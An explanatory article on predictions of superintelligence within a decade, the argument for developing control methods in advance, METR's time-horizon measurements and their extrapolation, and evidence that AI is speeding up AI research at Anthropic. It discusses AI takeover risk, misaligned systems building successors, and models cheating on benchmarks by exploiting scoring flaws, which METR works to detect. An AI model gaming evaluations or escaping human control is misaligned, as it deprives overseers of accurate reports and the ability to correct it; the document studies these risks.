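# Predictions of superintelligence within a decade and the case for controlling it in advance

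## What is being predicted, and how the argument runs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies say they intend to, and some of the people who run them think it is close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and warned in the same post that people might lose control of it. Others who expect superintelligence soon share this worry, and many of them conclude that people must have ways to keep such a system under human direction before anyone builds it.

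Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar term, roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Writers define it so differently that two forecasts of "AGI" may be about different events. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

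Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Control is a broader term, meaning that people can direct, correct and stop a system, whether because it is aligned or because outside safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on what it can access, would restrain it even if it were not. In some technical papers, "control" refers only to the outside safeguards. Lead time is the interval between the start of serious safety work and the arrival of the system that needs it. A company that begins work in 2026 on a safeguard for a system that arrives in 2031 has five years of lead time, however long the safeguard takes to build.

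### Early versions of the idea

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was already worried when computers could barely play chess that people might understand their machines too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. People could in principle work out what such a machine was doing, he wrote, but perhaps only long after it had done it, so human understanding had to keep pace with the machine's performance. He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until unsold stock bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, added the idea of self-improvement. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and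 asking it to design a better one. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

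In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made Good's proviso his main subject. He called it the control problem, and argued that people would need a solution before the first superintelligence because they might not get a second attempt. The book begins with a fable that illustrates both the case for preparing early and the most awkward objection to it. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help the flock. One suggests learning to tame owls first, but the others reply that finding an egg is hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind soon discover how difficult it is to work out taming with no owl to practise on.

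### What counts as superintelligence

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must far surpass the best individual at every intellectual activity, so one that beat every physicist at physics but wrote bad comedy would not qualify. This breadth helps his argument because designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines more or less by definition.

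The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "Essentially" allows for a few gaps in a system's abilities. "All humans" is ambiguous, since it could mean each person individually, as in Good, or everyone combined. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together would "certainly count", which leaves the minimum unclear. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets a lower bar, outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and claims that leading experts expect systems of that kind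 in under ten years. That forecast does not extend to the petition's more demanding definition.

OpenAI defined superintelligence by comparison with AGI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and a footnote explains that the company chose "superintelligence" over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". OpenAI was unsure how fast the technology would move, so it aimed at the harder target. The footnote gives no test for whether a system has reached that level. Two months earlier, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023), in *Governance of superintelligence*, had also described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI. Yet the AI they thought conceivable within ten years would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. That would be an enormous change,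 but that description alone does not meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans are better than the median professional. Outside chess and a few other fields, nobody can measure such gaps, but the definition does make clear that an AI that only equals the top experts is not superintelligent.

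### Milestones on the way

Since superintelligence is hard to measure, forecasters often date earlier events that they might actually recognise. The AI Futures Project divides the route by the kind of work that AI takes over, and its milestones come in this order:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** An AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, in place of its entire programming staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts this as a choice: the company would sooner lay off its software engineers than give up its coding AI.
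- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** An AI that can do the whole of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again describe a staffing decision: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group writes "AGI" in its charts of 2026, this is what it means, a much stricter sense than the usual one.

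An AC and a SAR differ in a skill that the group calls research taste. A company whose AI writes all the code still needs people to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Once AI can do this as well as the best human researcher, people are no longer needed, and AI systems can build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the mechanism behind Good's explosion.

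The order is partly a forecast. The definitions almost guarantee that an AC comes before a SAR, but they don't require AI to master AI research before it masters other fields, such as law. The group's model tracks ability at AI research and converts it into general ability using a step the group calls very rough. Results after a SAR also varied widely in its December 2025 simulations. In some, superintelligence came within months, while in others progress fizzled until the company had more computing power. As of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, with a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

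### The argument in five steps

The case for working on control in advance has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligence may arrive within about ten years.
2. Present methods would not keep it under human direction.
3. If control failed, people might be unable to restore it afterwards.
4. Adequate methods take years to develop and check.
5. So the work on those methods must start, and perhaps finish, before superintelligence exists.

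Premise 3 puts the deadline before the system's arrival. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer largely by studying the ones that failed, and if people could learn from a loss of control in the same way, they would not need to have control methods ready in advance. Premise 4 makes the starting date earlier, because if adequate methods took only two months to develop, a company could wait until its system was nearly ready.

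Premise 2 has stronger and weaker versions. Sutskever and Leike stated flatly that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They chiefly had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Christiano (2026), who helped invent that technique, is more guarded in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes, and that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. The weaker version is enough for the argument, because if people cannot undo the failure, an even chance of it is reason enough to want better methods first.

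Together the premises lead to a condition that one can write as an inequality:

*time that safety work needs ≤ time left before the system that needs it*

If superintelligence is ten years away and learning to control it takes seven, the work can start as late as three years from now. If superintelligence is only five years away, the work is already two years behind, and people must either do it faster or delay superintelligence. OpenAI's 2023 plan is a real example. In July 2023 the company gave itself four years to do the work, and it believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Arrival at the end of 2029 would have left about two and a half years to spare, but arrival before July 2027 would have come before the work was due to be finished.

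Both sides of the inequality are harder to estimate than that sum suggests. The work on the left side includes convincing other people. OpenAI said that solving the problem meant providing evidence and arguments that persuade the machine learning and safety community. The Future of Life Institute's petition goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A method that works but can't yet be verified would meet neither standard.

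The time to establish control may run out before superintelligence arrives. Lifland and colleagues set the deadline at the SAR. They write that companies are not on track to align one, and that a misaligned SAR that built its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. In a November 2026 post on thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that a "timeline" might count down to, including a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That is arguably the date that matters for the argument, and it is harder to observe than any of the milestones.

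### How probable the near date has to be

Premise 1 uses the word "may", and the argument needs no stronger claim. As an invented example, suppose the safety work takes eight years, and a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within eight years and a 35% chance within twelve. Work that starts today has a 20% chance of finishing too late, and waiting four years raises that to 35%. The forecaster therefore has good reason to begin now despite thinking an early arrival unlikely, provided the harm would be very large and the research would cost little by comparison. The position paper *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) likewise calls AGI "still a distant goal" but urges work on aligning superintelligence anyway. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but says a plan is bad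 if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

The probability matters more when the proposed remedy is more demanding. A one-in-five chance could easily justify a research programme, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether it justifies an international ban on superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for such a ban and supports it with a stronger form of premise 2, that no technical solution is in sight.

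One can also accept the near date and reject the conclusion. Somebody who expects superintelligence in five years may think that today's training methods, with some fixes, will also work on it. Or they may expect the serious failures to appear first in weaker systems, which people can still switch off. Another objection is that if AI systems can do most of the safety research themselves, the work might take months instead of years. The AI Futures Project, quoted by CBS News, complains that the industry "has convinced itself" that it can work out control "on the fly". That is an opponent's description, but it identifies the premise in dispute, which is the fourth.

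The five lines also leave out a step in the argument, which is that starting early helps only if people can do useful work before they have the system to study. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable found that hard. A critic could grant every stated premise and still say that most research done now will turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine.

Others dispute the date. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. That is a judgment about the present, and it leaves open how fast the systems will improve. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. The lower end of that range is compatible with premise 1. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges the date more directly by disputing the forecasters' evidence.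 Citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

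## How measured trends are turned into dates

The benchmark trends that Naam disputes come mainly from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do unaided. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, the time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. Forecasters extrapolate this growth to estimate when a model will be able to do a month's or a year's work. The calculation is simple, but it is much harder to say whether the growth will continue and what a long horizon on METR's tasks means for other kinds of work.

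### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

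METR's task set, introduced in January 2026, has 228 self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. A typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time.

METR then connects the model to software that lets it run code and use other tools, and gives it six attempts at each task. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. To find where success turns into failure, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near zero:

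*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR picks the *a* and *b* that best fit the model's results. The curve crosses 50% where *a* equals *b*·log₂ *t*, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). The regression uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty.

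A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents (models that act through software tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may do much better or worse on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes under METR's older task set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

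The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### The measurements so far

The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 re-estimate of 14 models with its enlarged task set. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), which took them from METR's website, and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others.

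| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
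| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so its current figures for the first five models may differ somewhat.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, for 2019 to 2025. The three oldest models in that calculation have been tested only on the older task set. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and for models released since 2024 it is 89 days. The "four months" cited in many news reports is close to the 131-day figure.

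The recent trend is faster partly because the set of tasks changed. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend line even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

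METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on public models' ability to contribute to AI research. METR added tasks far longer than those in the original set and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. The models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

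### Extending the line

To turn a horizon into a date, one counts the doublings between the present horizon and a target, and multiplies by the doubling time:

*waiting time = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × doubling time*

If the present horizon is 16 hours, a target of one working month (167 hours) is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings away. The dates below are counted from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

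| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 months: March 2027 | 20 months: January 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 15 months: July 2027 | 30 months: November 2028 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 22 months: March 2028 | 45 months: February 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the one-year date by about two years. The starting point matters less. At the 131-day rate, every date would be about four months later if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, and nearly eight months earlier if it was 55 hours.

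None of these dates is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. A model with a one-year horizon would complete about half of year-long tasks like METR's, and METR compares that work with what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do. Even a very long horizon wouldn't show that a model can outdo the best people, since the model could complete a year of competent programming without having an idea as good as a leading scientist's.

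Other fields may also be far behind software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon were a hundred times shorter than software's but grew equally fast, it would trail by 6.6 doublings, or about two and a half years at 131 days per doubling. Forecasters who want a date for superintelligence therefore have to add assumptions about what a long horizon in software lets an AI company do next.

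### A second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

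A point on the index has no obvious meaning, so forecasters convert points into task lengths. Naam describes the usual rule, which is based on the models METR had tested. Among those models, a gain of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023.

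The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from METR's results. If both series rose steadily over the same years, the conversion had to give roughly METR's rate. The index does, however, cover models that are too capable for METR's older tasks. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is also an extrapolation, and METR has almost nothing in that range to check it against.

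High scores on the index also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How solid the measurements are

A test can show where a model's ability ends only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR had increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether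 the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

The human timings are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertain timings and for attempts where the person failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

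An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by about five months at 131 days per doubling. An error in the doubling time shifts it much more, because the error grows with every doubling still to come. ErnestScribbler identifies one flaw that could affect the doubling time, though he could not test for it. If METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

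Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, makes the more basic objection that the time a person needs for a task is not a good measure of how hard it is for a machine. Computers instantly do some sums that would take a person days, and they have long struggled with things people do at a glance. He also objects to calling a model capable of a task it fails half the time.

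METR's defenders can reply that, within its own set of tasks, the time a task takes humans does predict where AI systems fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with a more flexible statistical model on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system that can do the two-minute tasks can therefore do many of the half-hour tasks too. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

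METR puts GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at a time horizon of about five or six minutes, so a trend that starts in 2024 begins in the range where gains came easily. This may partly explain the 89-day doubling time. But growth stayed fast after models passed the half-hour mark. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling roughly every 113 days. Those are only two models, with wide confidence intervals, but they make it hard to dismiss the recent speed as a quirk of the short tasks.

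Marcus objects to the 50% threshold, and the effect of raising it can be measured. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 70 minutes when the required success rate is 80%. For Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours. That is 5.4 doublings short of a working month, compared with 3.4 for the 50% horizon, and the two extra doublings add nearly nine months at the 131-day rate. METR says the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If so, a stricter standard delays the date without changing the slope. METR has no reliable figure for 99%, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The reliability needed depends on the work. A person who can check an answer in a minute may be happy with a model that is right half the time, but a company that wants to leave AI research to its models needs more.

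The large gap between the two horizons also means the fitted curve is shallow. For Opus 4.6, doubling a task's length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to about 40%. A ten-point error in the measured success rate can therefore double or halve the horizon.

Errors of that size can come from cheating. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. As an invented example, suppose a model like Opus 4.6 solves half of the 12-hour tasks legitimately and passes another tenth of tasks at every length by cheating. If METR counted the cheating as success, the model's horizon would be about 24 hours instead of 12. In June 2026 METR said it could not produce a robust figure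 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert presents this as a case of a model cheating.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a definite test of success. In most jobs, people have to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and change their plans along the way, and they may still disagree about whether the result is good. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of running an automatic test. One likely reason is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, as with the choice of a new research direction.

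Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's scale are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. People had expected some discrepancy, since an expert who already knows a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but not one this large.

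If ability on real work lagged by a constant factor, the near dates would move later but still be fairly close. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take about 22 months at 131 days each. Naam accepts that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, so the stronger part of his case is that ability on real tasks is also growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

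The company's figures for longer tasks show faster growth. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on these longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least close to METR's long-run rate.

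Both findings can be true, because the agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach 80%. Their success also varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. As iXBT notes, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. The figures understate the progress if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the agents' weak spots. The results on real research tasks give good reason to distrust the level of METR's horizons, but they don't yet establish that the growth has stopped or become slow.

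### Whether the causes of growth will last

METR preferred an exponential trend because it fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried. METR had seen no sign of slowing, so it rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data cannot rule out a later slowdown. Judging whether growth will slow requires looking at what has been driving it.

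The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that much of the recent progress has come from inference scaling, or letting a model do more computation each time it works on a problem. This can raise scores quickly, but users pay for the extra computation on every task, and at some point hiring a person would be cheaper. If Ord is right, growth should fall back towards its pace before 2024 as costs rise. The best reply is that models of a given ability keep becoming more efficient, so a result that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year. These gains weaken Ord's objection, but they remove it only if they lower costs as fast as longer tasks raise them.

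Reinforcement learning may have given a similar temporary boost. Companies at first used little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount many times over without building much more capacity. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, the computing power used for it can grow only as fast as the total does. People who expect early dates can point out that horizons grew faster after 2024 without a matching increase in the growth of computing power. That suggests progress depends less on computing power than people had thought, and that another new method could have the same effect.

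Computing power is still one of the main inputs, and the one most directly limited by money and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 1,800. Cheaper and more efficient chips would cover part of the increase, but companies would have to meet the rest by spending more and building more power stations.

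The same paper estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and it cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three. Combined with growth in computing power, these improvements amount to a factor of about 40 a year. If companies stopped increasing their computing power and both kinds of improvement continued at the same rate, the factor would fall to 9. If horizons follow this combined figure, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 220, and a one-year horizon would arrive in the middle of 2030 instead of late 2028. However, a shortage of computing power would probably slow the improvements too, because researchers need it to test new algorithms, while AI systems that take over part of the research could speed the improvements up.

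## How AI that does AI research could shorten the time left

Recursive self-improvement could bring the predicted dates forward long before it produced anything like Good's intelligence explosion. If AI helps a company build its next model only somewhat sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after it, any forecast date based on past trends would have to move earlier.

The usual argument for expecting such a loop compares growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the world's research effort at under 5% a year, and claims that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This faster growth makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the research. Suppose AI systems do 1% of the research in some field, and their contribution grows tenfold every year while the human contribution stays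 the same. After one year the total has risen by 9%, which people might not notice. After two years it has doubled, and after three it is eleven times what it was.

### A model of the loop

More research labour does not have to mean faster progress, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists who study growth often describe the two effects with one equation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−b) · L^k*

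- *A* is the software level, meaning how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing hardware, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves.
- *L* is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- *k* is how much extra labour helps. If *k* is 1, twice the labour gives twice the speed. If *k* is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers.
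- *b* is how quickly improvements become harder to find. If *b* is 0, they don't. If *b* is 0.5, the same labour produces half the growth rate once the software is four times as good.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *L^k / A^b*. With a fixed staff, this rate falls as the software improves. But if AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour on the same chips, then *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A^(k−b)*. If *k* is larger than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant and progress is exponential. If *k* is smaller, it falls, even though AI does all the research.

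Small differences between *k* and *b* have large effects. If *k* exceeds *b* by 0.32, each doubling of *A* takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take about 18 months, instead of 40 at a constant pace, and the tenth takes 16 days. If *b* exceeds *k* by the same amount, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and ten of them take 11 years. The acceleration can't continue indefinitely, because the equation would then produce infinitely many doublings within 20 months. Something the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to train a model, would have to limit it.

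The condition is also harder to meet while people still do part of the research. If doubling *A* raises total research labour by only about 40%, so that *L* grows as the square root of *A*, then *k* must be more than twice *b* for progress to accelerate. This is one reason the AI Futures Project puts so much emphasis on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which a company no longer needs human researchers. Before then, AI assistance could speed up research considerably without producing self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published by METR, introduces a paper on whether the feedback could ever be that strong.

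The equation holds hardware fixed, but better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and creates a slower feedback loop. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so most arguments about a sudden intelligence explosion concern software.

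### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders long had to rely mainly on what AI companies chose to publish to judge whether this loop had started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on Anthropic's internal records, which METR's staff studied from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on thezvi, these records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's progress in making training more efficient, its use of computing power, the amount of code it produced and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though Anthropic put particularly sensitive topics off limits.

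Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

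Unreleased models contributed to this result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document describing the model's abilities and risks), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. If the best evidence of acceleration comes from models the public can't use, people who follow only public benchmarks will learn of it late.

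METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, an 80% share means that it would have sped up by about 20% without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

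The evidence that AI caused the speedup is weaker than the evidence that progress sped up. An index of test scores can show that models are improving faster, but not why. METR says interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but finds them hard to interpret. Ruling out training compute removes the most obvious alternative explanation but leaves others, such as better management, new hires or a few good ideas that people had on their own.

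The estimate of speed could be too high or too low. METR says it may be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, its acceleration overstates how much AI is speeding up progress at the frontier. Growth rates in Epoch AI's and OpenAI's versions of the index have not come close to doubling, although the versions may not be fully comparable. In support of a higher estimate, METR notes that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

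People still direct the research. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further by default.

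### Evidence that the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, which they did. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that an exact account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

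That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical details, but, as METR itself says, it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment more than is ideal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it can publish. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

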